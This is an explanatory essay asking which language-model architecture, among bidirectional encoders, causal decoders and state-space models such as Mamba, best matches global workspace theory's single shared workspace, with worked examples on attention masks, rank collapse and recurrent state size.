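# Bidirectional encoders, state-space models and causal decoders: which architecture best fits a single global workspace

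## What a single workspace requires and how the three architectures pass information

In 1988 the cognitive scientist Bernard Baars introduced global workspace theory, which describes how the many specialised processes that make up a mind can share information. He proposed that most mental work happens in parallel and outside awareness, and that a little information at a time enters a shared workspace, where every other process can use it. The theory began as an explanation of how the things people are conscious of differ from the many more things their brains do unnoticed. Researchers have since applied it to neural networks, and in 2026 several groups looked for a workspace inside language models.

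Language models differ in how one word of a text can affect the processing of another. A bidirectional encoder can use every word in the text, earlier or later, when processing each word. A causal decoder, the kind of network behind most chatbots, can use only that word and the ones before it. A state-space model, of which the Mamba family is the best known, carries a fixed-size summary of the text forward and updates it at each word. According to global workspace theory, a mind has one workspace. Which of these networks comes closest to having exactly one depends on what the theory requires and how each network passes information. Few authors have compared all three, so much of any answer must be inferred from the theory and the architectures. Because "workspace" is a functional term, one can ask how many workspaces a system has without first deciding whether the system feels anything.

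### The theory and its four conditions

Baars described the brain as a society of specialists with a common working memory in which "only one consistent content can be dominant at any given moment" (quoted in *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates*). The theory can apply to machines because these specialists are pieces of information processing without fixed locations in the brain.

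*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent statement of the theory. It collects three invited responses to a paper on language models. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed a neural version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, wrote the first response. They describe conscious processing as a function in which the brain temporarily selects one piece of information and broadcasts it to all receiving processors, so that any of them can read it and act on it. The selection matters as much as the broadcast. Someone attending closely to one thing can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit, and a second task that arrives while the first still occupies the workspace may have to wait hundreds of milliseconds. A single workspace may still hold more than one concept.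 Dehaene and Naccache put human working memory at three or four items, and they allow that several active concepts may be facets of a single state of mind.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, describe the same contrast as parallel processing in the modules versus serial processing in the workspace. They adopt a list of five main modules from the neuroscientific literature: perception, long-term memory, evaluation, attention and motor control. These modules differ in kind, which will matter when deciding what the modules of a language model are.

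The second response in the collection, by Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long (2026), breaks the theory into four conditions. First, the system must have modules, which are specialised subsystems that work in parallel and can each do sophisticated processing internally. Second, the modules must connect to a workspace of limited capacity, so some form of selective attention has to choose what enters it. Third, the information in the workspace must be broadcast to all the modules. (In the summary given in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, it goes back to the input systems as well as onward to planning, reasoning and report.) Fourth, selection must depend on what the workspace already holds. Someone working out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in their head first gets 21, and holding that result in the workspace leads them to double it and then add 7. State-dependent selection lets the system use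 the workspace to call on modules one after another in this way.

The conditions define a workspace but don't specify how many a system has. Together, the bottleneck and the broadcast imply that modules belong to the same workspace when they compete for the same limited space and receive the same contents from it. If the perceptual modules competed for one space and the motor modules for another, and each group received contents only from its own, the system would have two workspaces, neither of them global. No published source states this rule in quite this form, but Butlin and his co-authors come close, since they take broadcast to mean distributing the same information to each module.

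### One workspace now, and the same one later

A system can fail to have a single workspace in two ways. First, it might have several at once. Dehaene and Naccache wonder whether a suitably partitioned language model could host two workspaces that occasionally disagree, like the hemispheres of a split-brain patient. Second, it might have one workspace at a time, but a different one from moment to moment. Text-generating models run the network anew for each small step of output, and it is not obvious that whatever serves as a workspace in one run is still there in the next. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long ask a parallel question about experience, which is whether each run might be conscious separately or experience might be integrated across the whole sequence of runs.

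Whether a network has only one workspace at a time and whether the same workspace lasts through the text are separate questions. A network could gather everything into a single workspace during each run, then build a new one from scratch for the next word. Another network could have two workspaces side by side that both last for the whole text.

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long also separate three claims that people often conflate when they say a model has a global workspace. The weakest is that the model has a privileged set of representations, which it can report and use flexibly in reasoning, while most of its processing is inaccessible. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, which requires something to unify them, such as a set of mechanisms they all interact with. The strongest is that the stream has the structure the theory describes, with modules to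 integrate and the same content going to each. They illustrate the gap between the first two claims with an imagined model that has a privileged set but no unified stream. Some of its representations are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, through separate routes and with little influence on each other. They don't think real models work this way, but it would make no sense to ask whether such a model had one workspace or many, because nothing would unify the set.

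So "a single workspace" must mean at least a stream. Evidence for a stream would include limited capacity, competition for entry that the current contents influence, and effects shared by all representations in the stream and by no others. Butlin and his co-authors judged the evidence for a privileged set strong and the evidence for a stream suggestive in the language-model study they were asked to assess. They also note that the full workspace picture is contested, and probably idealised, even for the human brain, so an inexact match should not weigh too heavily against a network.

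### Sharing a format and sharing a store

The word "shared" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a common format or a common store. Ten accountants share a format if they keep separate ledgers in the same notation, and a store if they all write in one ledger. Either arrangement lets one accountant use another's figures. The single ledger is an obvious thing to count as one workspace, but people will disagree about whether ten ledgers in the same notation make one workspace or ten.

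A shared format is a way of encoding concepts that many parts of a network can read, wherever the content is located. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that prompted the commentaries, that a shared format lets the network write an intermediate result once for many processes to read. Their proposed workspace, the J-space, consists of representations in such a format inside causal decoders.

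A shared store is a single place or state that holds the content itself. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) describes a language model with such a store built in. In each round of processing, the modules submit packets of information, which compete based on the current goal and the workspace's previous state. The workspace then sends one message of 640 numbers to every module before it next reads from memory or updates itself. This model meets all four conditions by design, and its store is an identifiable component. Standard encoders, decoders and state-space models have no dedicated workspace component, so the question is whether their ordinary wiring and training produce something equivalent.

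### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's position is its place in the sequence. The network keeps a separate vector, a long list of numbers, for each position. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. A forward pass is one run through the whole stack.

Encoders and causal decoders are both transformers. In a transformer, the vector at each position is called the residual stream because each layer adds its result to the existing vector and passes on the sum. In the causal decoders that Gurnee and colleagues describe, the residual stream initially encodes little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, multiplying it by one fixed matrix gives scores for the next token. They call the residual stream a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes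 to. This is accurate within a single position, but each position has its own residual stream.

Traffic between positions goes through attention. At each position the network computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the reading position with the keys at every position that the reader may consult, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. The blend, after a further transformation, goes into the reader's residual stream. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, a preprint on workspace-like dynamics in language models, gives the update that one layer makes at position i in a form close to this:

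new x_i = x_i + Attention_i(x_1, …, x_n) + MLP(x_i)

Here x_i is the residual stream at position i, n is the number of positions, and the MLP is a small network that works on each position alone. Only the attention term involves other positions. In an encoder it covers the whole text, while a causal decoder applies a causal mask that blocks every position after i. The mask also prevents later positions from changing the keys and values of earlier ones, so the decoder can store these in a key-value cache and reuse them as the text grows.

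Mamba has residual streams too, one per position, but no attention. Each layer instead carries a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates as it processes the text from left to right. At each token, the layer lets part of the old state fade, adds the new input, and computes its output from the result. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, describe the residual stream as local to a token and the state as a compression of everything up to that token. They treat the two as simultaneous places to look for content, not as rival memory systems.

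### "The bank was muddy"

Take a four-word sentence, and suppose that each word is one token. "Bank" is ambiguous until "muddy" arrives and points to a river.

In an encoder, the position of "bank" can attend to "muddy" in the first layer, and its residual stream can shift towards the riverside meaning. In the second layer, the other three positions can read the updated vector. After a few layers, every position, including "The", may carry some information about the sentence's resolved meaning.

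A causal decoder never revises the vector at "bank" in this way. That position attends only to "The" and itself, so later words cannot change it. Gurnee and colleagues' method relies on the same fact, since a small change to the residual stream at one position can alter the final layer only at that position and later ones. The decoder can still resolve the ambiguity at "muddy", which attends to the vector at "bank" and can therefore encode that the bank is a river's edge. Later positions can then attend to both the resolved meaning at "muddy" and the original, ambiguous vector at "bank".

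In a state-space model, "bank" changes the state of each layer. "Was" changes those states slightly, or perhaps hardly at all. When "muddy" comes in, each layer updates a state that already contains information from "bank", so the layer's output can reflect the two words together. As in the decoder, the residual stream at the position of "bank" is not revised. Unlike in the decoder, later tokens can't access that old vector, only a state in which the ambiguous reading and its correction are already mixed.

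The points above describe what each architecture allows. Experiments would have to show whether a particular trained network resolves the meaning of "bank" at the first opportunity, or at all.

The permitted reads in one layer can be set out word by word.

| Position | Bidirectional encoder | Causal decoder | State-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | The, bank, was, muddy | The | the state after "The" |
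| bank | The, bank, was, muddy | The, bank | the state after "bank" |
| was | The, bank, was, muddy | The, bank, was | the state after "was" |
| muddy | The, bank, was, muddy | The, bank, was, muddy | the state after "muddy" |
| Reads per layer | 16 | 10 | 4 |

For n positions, a bidirectional encoder has n² connections, a causal decoder has n(n + 1)/2 and a state-space model has n. At 1,000 tokens, the totals are 1,000,000, 500,500 and 1,000 respectively. These figures are arithmetic from the wiring rules, and no one has published them as a result about workspaces.

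### Why the counts leave the question open

These numbers don't settle which architecture fits best, because the encoder's 16 suits a workspace understood mainly as broadcast, while the state-space model's 4 suits one understood mainly as a bottleneck. Rahbar emphasizes broadcast. He holds that attention-based transformers differ from Mamba in the feature that the theory treats as critical for global broadcast, which he calls "content-dependent all-to-all routing". But all-to-all routing is not among the four things he lists as required by the theory (a shared broadcast medium, competitive inhibition, self-amplifying recurrent activity and a capacity limit). Most of the transformers he tested are causal decoders, which allow only 10 reads out of 16, and he tested no bidirectional encoder. A hub can also reach every module with few connections, as in the model in *Does the Workspace Do the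 Work?*, where every module gets the broadcast from one message.

An encoder can have many connections and still fail to broadcast. The theory requires the same content to reach every module, but each position in an encoder forms its own query, so the four positions in the example may take four different blends from the same four sources. A permitted read may also have a weight close to zero. The count of 16 therefore doesn't show whether a broadcast occurs. Mamba's count of 4 is no more reliable as evidence of a single workspace, because it covers only one layer and each read is of a different version of that layer's state. The Mamba-2 model that Wang and Reid studied has 64 such blocks, each with its own state, so the short sentence involves 256 reads of 64 different states. Calling these states a single workspace requires explaining what binds them together.

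The table counts reads between positions, but positions differ from modules as usually understood. Every position in a layer runs the same computation with the same learned weights, whereas a perceptual system and a motor system are specialized for different tasks. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long suggest that a language model may consist of many circuits that vary widely in sophistication and are more or less integrated with one another. If those circuits are the nearest thing to modules, the relevant reads are between circuits, and the table does not count them.

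The totals also don't show whether a workspace persists. Suppose the sentence becomes "The bank was muddy today." A standard encoder has to run again over all five words, with 25 reads per layer, and may change the vector at every position. The decoder keeps the first four positions unchanged and adds five reads per layer for the new one. Mamba updates each layer's state once more and keeps no separate copy of the earlier state.

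## The case for bidirectional encoders: every position can read every other

Within a single run, a bidirectional encoder gives each position wider access to the rest of the text than a causal decoder or a state-space model does. However, it has to run again over the whole text whenever a word arrives, which counts against it if a workspace must last. Masked diffusion models and some state-space models also pass information in both directions, but the clearest example is an encoder such as Google's BERT, released in 2018 and still the best known of its kind.

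### One set of contents for every reader

An encoder's obvious advantage is availability. "Muddy" was one layer away from every other word in "The bank was muddy", and the same would be true in a 500-word text. Encoders take account of word order because their input includes each token's position, but order doesn't restrict which positions can read which.

All the positions in an encoder layer read from the same set of vectors, while each position in a causal decoder reads from a different set. In the four-word sentence, the only vector in all four of the decoder's sets is the one at "The". If a workspace is whatever every process can read, an encoder layer has a single workspace containing every vector, while the decoder's equivalent contains only the vector at the first word. This argument is inferred from how the positions are connected, and it is probably the best one available for encoders.

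*On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) offers a precise way to compare full and causal attention, although it is not about workspaces. It treats the mask as a graph, with an arrow from position j to position i wherever i can read j. A position is a centre if arrows lead from it to every other position, directly or in several steps. Every position is a centre under full attention, but under a causal mask only the first position is, and it can read only itself.

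In the first layer, "bank" and "muddy" read each other's original vectors. In the second, each reads a vector that already includes information from the other, so "muddy" can shift towards the sense of wet earth and away from, say, muddled accounts. A decoder allows only half of this exchange, because "bank" never reads "muddy". Baars wanted the workspace to hold one consistent content at a time, and repeated mutual adjustment, once per layer, is a plausible way to arrive at a consistent reading.

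The two kinds of attention differ by one restriction. For a reader at position i and a source at position j, the network computes a score R_ij, which is the product of i's query and j's key divided by √d, where d is the length of those vectors. It then turns scores into weights:

full attention: A_ij = exp(R_ij) / [exp(R_i1) + … + exp(R_in)], for every j

causal attention: A_ij = exp(R_ij) / [exp(R_i1) + … + exp(R_ii)], for j ≤ i, and A_ij = 0 for j > i

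In both bidirectional encoders and causal decoders, position i receives the weighted sum A_i1 v_1 + … + A_in v_n, where v_j is the value vector at position j. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, write the causal version with the full formula and add minus infinity to each forbidden score, which makes the corresponding weight zero because the exponential of minus infinity is zero. Ordinary scores have exponentials above zero, so each position in an encoder gives every other position some weight, however small.

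### Sharing content and erasing differences

Mixing positions more thoroughly doesn't always bring a network closer to having one workspace. For example, suppose that three positions hold the numbers 0, 3 and 6, and that each position gives equal weight to everything it can read. Suppose also that the network has no residual connection (the step that adds a layer's result to the existing vector), so each position keeps only what it has just read.

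| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| After one full-attention layer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After one causal layer | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| After two causal layers | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Full attention makes the positions identical in one step, which erases their original contents even though the result can resemble a perfect broadcast. Starting values of 1, 3 and 5 would have produced the same result, so no later layer could recover which values were there at the start. The causal layers also erase differences, but more slowly, and they move every value towards that of the first position, which never changes.

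With the residual connection restored, one full-attention layer adds the average, 3, to each position, turning 0, 3 and 6 into 3, 6 and 9. The next adds 6 and gives 9, 12 and 15. Every position has received something from all the others, and neighboring positions still differ by 3, though these gaps are now smaller relative to the values themselves. Wang and colleagues measure this with token similarity, the share of the vectors' total squared size that lies in their common average. Here it rises from 0.60 to 0.86 and then to 0.96. This example has only one number per position, so that number has to hold both common and private content, whereas a vector with hundreds of entries can keep them in different directions.

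Equal weights also broadcast poorly because they select nothing. If all three positions gave nearly all their weight to the third, the residual version would give about 6, 9 and 12. Each position would have received the same selected item and kept its own content, which is much closer to what the theory describes. An encoder can do this, but its architecture doesn't force all three positions to attend to the same item.

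### Rank collapse

In real networks, researchers study the erasing of differences under the name of rank collapse. The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions among them, and when all the vectors are the same the rank is one. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that attention alone drives a network towards this state extremely fast. They find the single vector closest to all positions and measure how far the positions lie from it, a distance that can be called the spread. For one layer with one attention head, the bound is

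new spread ≤ (4β / √d) × (old spread)³

where β limits the size of the layer's weights. If the factor in brackets were 1 and the spread started at 0.1, it would be at most 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two. The cube arises because the attention weights themselves depend on the differences between positions. As positions grow alike, readers form similar queries and choose similar blends, which makes the positions more alike still. The equal weights in the 0, 3, 6 example are the extreme case, and so the collapse took a single layer.

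The theorem guarantees collapse only when the initial spread is small and the weights are modest, but Dong and colleagues observed it more widely. They ran three trained transformers, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, on 128-token excerpts from Wikipedia biographies, and all three collapsed rapidly when the residual connections were removed. Those connections let information bypass every attention layer and arrive unchanged. The small networks that process each position separately can also slow the collapse. A more recent analysis, *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026), also concludes that adding an update to the existing vectors generically doesn't lower their rank, though it can when the weights are near zero.

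The choice of mask affects how quickly attention collapses, making positions indistinguishable. Wu and colleagues proved that attention alone collapses under any fixed mask with at least one centre, including the causal mask. Collapse is slower when positions can read only their neighbours, because content needs more layers to spread. Their bounds for networks with normalisation also suggest that collapse is slower with a causal mask than with full attention. They note that masks connecting positions in few steps let a network compute more with fewer layers but make it more prone to collapse. The wide access that makes an encoder attractive as a workspace therefore also puts it at greater risk of collapse.

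Normalisation, which rescales each position's vector to a standard size, can help prevent collapse, although Dong and colleagues had argued that it plays no role. Wu and colleagues found that some networks still collapse with it, but also constructed weights for which normalised attention keeps the positions apart indefinitely, at any rank from one to full. They measured four trained models (BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT) on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts. All four kept full rank through their layers, although their vectors crowded into a narrow range of directions. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes a worse outcome, in which many tokens in actual transformers become perfectly aligned. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile if "perfectly" is meant strictly, because exactly parallel vectors would lower the rank.

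Even together, residual connections and normalisation do not always prevent positions from becoming nearly identical. Wang and colleagues trained 48-layer causal decoders that had both, with the normalisation placed after each residual addition. At one learning rate, the network trained stably for 40,000 steps. At a rate one third higher, its positions became nearly identical around step 2,644, and the network was useless because its error stayed near what it would get by predicting each token according to its overall frequency. Before training, attention in these decoders behaves much like the equal-weight causal layers in the table, and when the researchers subtracted that averaging component, most of the growth in similarity disappeared.

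Collapse is therefore a weak objection to encoders, since trained ones avoid it. But it does mean that high similarity between positions isn't evidence that they share a workspace. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, GPT-2, a causal decoder, also showed the same crowding as BERT.

### Encoders and the four conditions

Specialist modules are hard to identify in any transformer. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, count each position as a module, whereas Butlin and his co-authors suggested circuits. Neither choice favours encoders over decoders, so the difference in how well they fit a global workspace has to come from the other conditions.

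Encoders fail most clearly on capacity. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes the workspace as "a common representational space of fixed capacity". An encoder's capacity grows with its input. With 1,024 numbers per position, each layer has about 4,000 numbers for a four-token sentence and about 8 million for an 8,000-token document, so no item has to be excluded to make room for another. Items do compete for attention, since the weights at each position sum to one and giving more to one source leaves less for the rest, but this competition happens separately at every position. In the theory, an item that fails to enter the workspace is unavailable to all the modules at once, whereas in an encoder a word that gets almost no weight at "bank" may get the most weight at "was".

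For the same reason, an encoder's broadcast is incomplete. Each position receives its own blend, adds it to its own vector, and keeps that vector to the end of the run.

Whether an encoder has state-dependent selection is harder to judge. What a position reads in the fifth layer depends on its query, which depends on what it gathered in the first four. An encoder could in principle compute 4 + 17 in its early layers and use the 21 to find the next operation. However, each position's own state guides what it reads, while global workspace theory requires the contents of the workspace to guide selection.

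A defender can answer that the whole layer is the workspace, private vectors included, because every position has access to all of it. In the analogy, the ten accountants keep separate ledgers, but all the ledgers lie open in one room. That is a fair description, and it gives each layer one shared store. But the store still has no limit that would force a choice between contents, and different positions can keep reading different vectors without ever getting the same information.

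### A summary token as the hub

BERT's CLS token might supply what is missing. BERT puts this special token, short for "classification", at the start of every input. It stands for no word, but its vector can gather information from the whole text. When BERT has to classify a text, a small added layer computes the answer from that one vector. CLS has a position like any other, so the words can also read it. It therefore seems very much like a hub, since it is a single vector of fixed size that can exchange information with every position.

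However, information can move between words without passing through CLS. The position for "bank" can read the position for "muddy" directly in any layer, and whatever doesn't fit into the CLS summary vector remains available at other positions. The classifier does rely on CLS, but it reads that vector after the last layer, when positions can no longer read each other, so its reliance isn't evidence that the words rely on CLS too.

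One could test whether CLS acts as a hub by blocking all direct reads between words, so that each word reads only itself and CLS. If a trained encoder kept most of its ability, CLS would be a hub, whereas a sharp drop in performance would mean the encoder had relied on the direct reads. A network trained from scratch under this restriction would have to use the hub, but it would no longer be an encoder in which every position can read every other.

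Being able to read a summary from a network also doesn't show that the network uses one. Gurnee and colleagues used a lens to find the J-space in causal decoders, and Huang and Wang (2026) adapted it to a vision encoder in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*. Huang and Wang read concepts both from single image patches and from the average over all patches, but they computed that average themselves.

### What adding a bottleneck takes

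Goyal and colleagues built the hub in and closed the direct routes. They replaced the attention between positions with a workspace made of a few slots, each of which is a vector, and every stage of processing has a writing step and a reading step:

write: M ← softmax(Q(M) K(X)ᵀ / √d) V(X)

read: x_i ← x_i + softmax(q(x_i) K(M)ᵀ / √d) V(M)

X contains the vectors at all positions, M contains the slots, and the softmax converts scores into weights, as before. In the writing step, the queries come from the slots and the keys and values come from the positions, so what is written depends on what the workspace already holds. A gate then controls how much the new content replaces the old. In the stricter version, only the k highest-scoring positions can write. In the reading step, all positions read the updated slots and add the result to their own vectors.

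Passing information through a few shared slots directly meets the conditions on capacity and state-dependent selection. Broadcast depends on the number of slots. With one slot, every position must give it a weight of 1, so all positions receive the same content. With several, positions can weight the slots differently, but they all draw on the same few items instead of the entire text. Slots also reduce the number of attention weights. With 1,000 positions and 8 slots, there are 8,000 weights for writing and 8,000 for reading, compared with a million for full attention.

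The workspace improved performance unevenly. On CATER, a set of videos in which the network must identify where a sometimes hidden object ends up, a transformer with ordinary attention got 70.8% right and the two workspace versions got 71.1% and 71.3%. The gain is small, and the spread across runs of the ordinary transformer was 0.44 points. A task with bouncing balls gives better evidence that the workspace's limited capacity matters. Goyal and colleagues added workspaces of different sizes to a modular network called SCOFF and scored how well it distinguished the balls from one another, where higher is better. The score was highest at intermediate sizes. It was 0.28 without a workspace, 0.15 with two slots, 0.49 with four, 0.92 with five, 0.89 with eight and 0.35 with ten.

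When every position may read the whole text, a single version of Goyal and colleagues' workspace can serve them all. This supports the encoder's claim to unity better than anything in a standard encoder does. A network that predicts a sequence step by step must keep earlier positions from receiving information from later ones, and a shared set of slots would leak it. For such networks, Goyal and colleagues keep a separate version of the workspace for each position, so a text of 1,000 tokens would have 1,000 workspaces.

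So bidirectional processing suits a single workspace well, provided someone adds the workspace. But positions in this design no longer read each other directly, and the case for encoders started from their ability to do so.

### Matched encoders and decoders

Comparisons between encoders and decoders usually involve models of different sizes trained on different data. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) removed most of these differences with Ettin, a suite of paired models in six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. Both models in a pair have the same data, dimensions and training schedule. The encoder has full attention and learned to fill in hidden tokens, while the decoder has a causal mask and learned to predict the next token.

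On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the encoder with 400 million parameters scored 91.3 and its partner decoder 88.2. The 150-million-parameter encoder, at 89.2, also beat that decoder, which is more than twice its size. Encoders were ahead as well on MS MARCO, a test of finding passages that answer a query. Weller and colleagues then trained the decoders on another 50 billion tokens to fill in hidden words, but the 400-million-parameter one still reached only 41.4 on MS MARCO, against the encoder's 42.2. The decoders did clearly better on average over ten generative tasks, although at 400 million parameters the encoder beat the decoder on one of them, a set of multiple-choice science questions called ARC (35.6 against 33.6).

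These results are good evidence about which model to use for which task, but little evidence about whether a model has a single global workspace. The mask and the training objective change together, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to bidirectional attention alone. A correct answer on MNLI also requires only that the right information reach the vector the classifier reads, whether through one shared hub or through many separate mixtures at different positions.

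A real bottleneck might even lower the scores. With a single limited workspace, people are slow when two tasks arrive together, and SCOFF did worse with two slots than with none. A more informative test with the Ettin pairs would put two unrelated problems in one text and make one harder. If both problems depended on the same limited workspace, accuracy on the unchanged one should fall. An encoder that handled them at separate positions could solve both with no loss of accuracy.

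## The case for state-space models: the past compressed into a running state

A state-space model fits the limited capacity of a global workspace much better than an encoder does. When it reaches word 5,001 of a text, it retains the first 5,000 only as a set of numbers no larger than the set it had after the first word. Earlier words can affect later processing only through those numbers.

So the state seems to meet two of the theory's requirements. Its fixed capacity forces contents to compete for space, and all later processing draws on the past through it. In a state-space layer, the words after "muddy" are all processed using the same summary of what came before, whereas a transformer can use different parts of the text for different words. If a workspace is a limited common store through which information has to pass, the recurrent state looks closer to one than anything in a standard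 transformer. This argument is an inference from the architecture. Wang and Reid make the more modest claim that the state carries workspace content in addition to the residual stream.

### Fading and replacing

Each state-space layer follows two equations:

s_t = A_t s_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t

Here x_t is the layer's input at token t, s_t is its state after that token, and y_t is its output. A_t sets how much of the old state is kept, B_t sets how strongly the input enters the state, and C_t sets which parts of the state reach the output. D_t passes some of the input straight to the output.

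Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0. Each step keeps half of the previous state (A = 0.5), B and C are 1, D is 0, and the inputs are 1, 2 and 3. The state is 1 after the first token, 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 2.5 after the second, and 0.5 × 2.5 + 3 = 4.25 after the third. Because C is 1 and D is 0, each output equals the state. The last output is a weighted sum of the inputs, 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3, in which older inputs have smaller weights.

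The inputs 3, 1 and 3 would also have produced 4.25, so the two histories can't be distinguished from this state alone. A second number with full retention (A = 1) would separate them, since it would reach 7 for these inputs and 6 for the earlier ones. Real layers have tens or hundreds of thousands of numbers and can separate far more histories, but with long enough texts, some histories must still produce the same state.

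If the retention is 0 at the third token only, the state becomes 0 × 2.5 + 3 = 3, and the first two inputs are lost. If C is 0 at that token instead, the output is 0, but the state is still 4.25 and can affect the output at the fourth token. A layer can therefore hold information without making it available. In global workspace theory, whatever is in the workspace is broadcast, so holding information there also makes it available.

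### How Mamba selects

Earlier state-space models, such as S4, used the same A, B and C at every token. They could treat a token according to when it arrived, but not according to what it was. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made B and C depend on the current input, along with a step size, Δ, that controls retention. A large Δ clears the old state and lets the new input in, while a small one leaves the state almost as it was. In the simplest case, with one number per state, their update becomes

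g_t = σ(w · x_t + b)

s_t = (1 − g_t) s_(t−1) + g_t x_t

where w and b are learned weights and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the old state is 2.5 and the new input is 3, a gate of 0.1 gives 2.55 and a gate of 0.9 gives 2.95.

The shares given to the old state and the new input sum to one, so they compete for entry: the layer can admit more of the new only by keeping less of the old. Unlike in an encoder, where each position runs its own competition, the displaced content is lost to anything that later reads from that layer. Gu and Dao's basic design comes closer to a single gate. A layer splits its input into parallel streams of numbers called channels, and they reasoned that all the channels should ignore an irrelevant token such as "um", so they used one value of Δ for every channel. The more flexible version they adopted lets the channels differ somewhat.

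Selection works well when only a few tokens matter. In the selective copying task, a model has to remember certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. A network with an S4 layer got 18.3% right, and the same network with input-dependent selection got 97.0%. Gu and Dao also trained a two-layer Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens to recall which token had followed a given token earlier in the sequence. Its accuracy was still perfect at just over a million tokens. None of the other methods worked beyond twice the training length, although memory limits kept Gu and Dao from testing the attention models past 16,384 tokens.

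### Sixty-four states

The Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models in Wang and Reid's study each have 64 layers, and each layer has its own state, which complicates the argument for a single workspace.

In Mamba, only the layer that holds a state can read it. One could still call the states a single distributed store, just as the chips in a computer make up one memory, but a computer can deliver any stored item to any program. Layer 10's state affects layer 40 only through what layer 10 adds to the residual stream at the current token, and the layers in between add their own results before layer 40 reads the stream. Nothing from layer 40's state reaches layer 10 while the network is processing a text.

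A defender might instead choose one layer's state as the workspace, perhaps in the middle of the stack. That would be a single store, but the other 63 states would carry information about the past without passing through it, just as words in an encoder can bypass the CLS token. If the chosen state were a hub, damaging it would remove content from the whole network, including content that other layers had stored separately.

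Even one layer's state is less unified than it sounds. Gu and Dao apply the recurrence to each channel independently, so a layer with 5,120 channels keeps 5,120 small states that don't mix during the update. The layer combines them only afterwards, when it projects its output back to the residual stream. On a strict count, each layer might therefore contain several thousand stores. I wouldn't press this objection too hard, since neurons also hold their own activity and nobody counts each one as a workspace.

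### What the gates depend on

Mamba also fits poorly with the condition that the workspace's contents must guide selection. A layer computes its gates from its current input, which a short filter may blend with the few tokens just before it, and not directly from the layer's previous state. In Goyal and colleagues' workspace, by contrast, the slots' contents help determine what gets written next.

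However, a gate in Mamba can indirectly reflect the states of all the layers below it. When "muddy" arrives, the first layer's gate can't reflect that layer's own state, in which "bank" has been building up. But the layer's output draws on that state and forms part of the second layer's input, so the second layer can admit "muddy" more strongly after "bank" than after, say, "explanation".

With 64 layers, there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 ways to pair a state with a gate. While the model reads a text, the state can influence the gate only in the 2,016 pairs where the state is in a lower layer than the gate. If the workspace is one layer's state, Mamba fails the condition, because that state never guides its own gate. If the workspace is all 64 states together, Mamba partly meets the condition, because states can influence gates in higher layers but not in lower ones. A trained model could also get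 round the restriction if a lower layer stored a copy of what a higher layer holds. Whether trained models do this has to be tested empirically.

### How small the state is

Whether a recurrent state is smaller than a key-value cache depends on the length of the text. Pythia-2.8B, a causal decoder, is a convenient comparison because it is about the size of the Mamba models and has the same width, 2,560 numbers per position. Gu and Dao double that width inside each Mamba layer, which gives 5,120 channels. The state dimension is how many numbers each channel keeps. The calculation below assumes 16 for Mamba-1 and 128 for Mamba-2. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the newest version of the architecture, also uses 128 for Mamba-2 in some of its comparisons.

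| | Layers | Numbers per layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 states | 64 | 5,120 × 16 = 81,920 | 5,242,880 |
| Mamba-2 states | 64 | 5,120 × 128 = 655,360 | 41,943,040 |
| Pythia-2.8B cache, for each token | 32 | 2 × 2,560 = 5,120 | 163,840 |

On these figures, Mamba-1's states are as large as Pythia's cache for 32 tokens, and Mamba-2's are as large as Pythia's cache for 256. State size is proportional to the state dimension, so halving the dimension would halve these token counts. For the four words of "The bank was muddy", Mamba-1's states are 8 times as large as Pythia's cache. At 2,048 tokens, Pythia's cache is 64 times as large as Mamba-1's states and 8 times as large as Mamba-2's.

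The states are small only compared with the cache for a long text. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, point out that 1,000 32-bit numbers can store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. By the same calculation, Mamba-1's states could in principle hold about ten million tokens. A single Mamba-1 layer keeps 128 times as many numbers as there are in one message broadcast by the purpose-built workspace in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*

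### A memory limit and a workspace bottleneck

Even a very small state would limit how much of the past survives, whereas a workspace bottleneck limits how much is available at once. One limit can exist without the other. Someone who reads one line at a time has the same narrow focus whether they own a ten-page notebook or an unlimited library.

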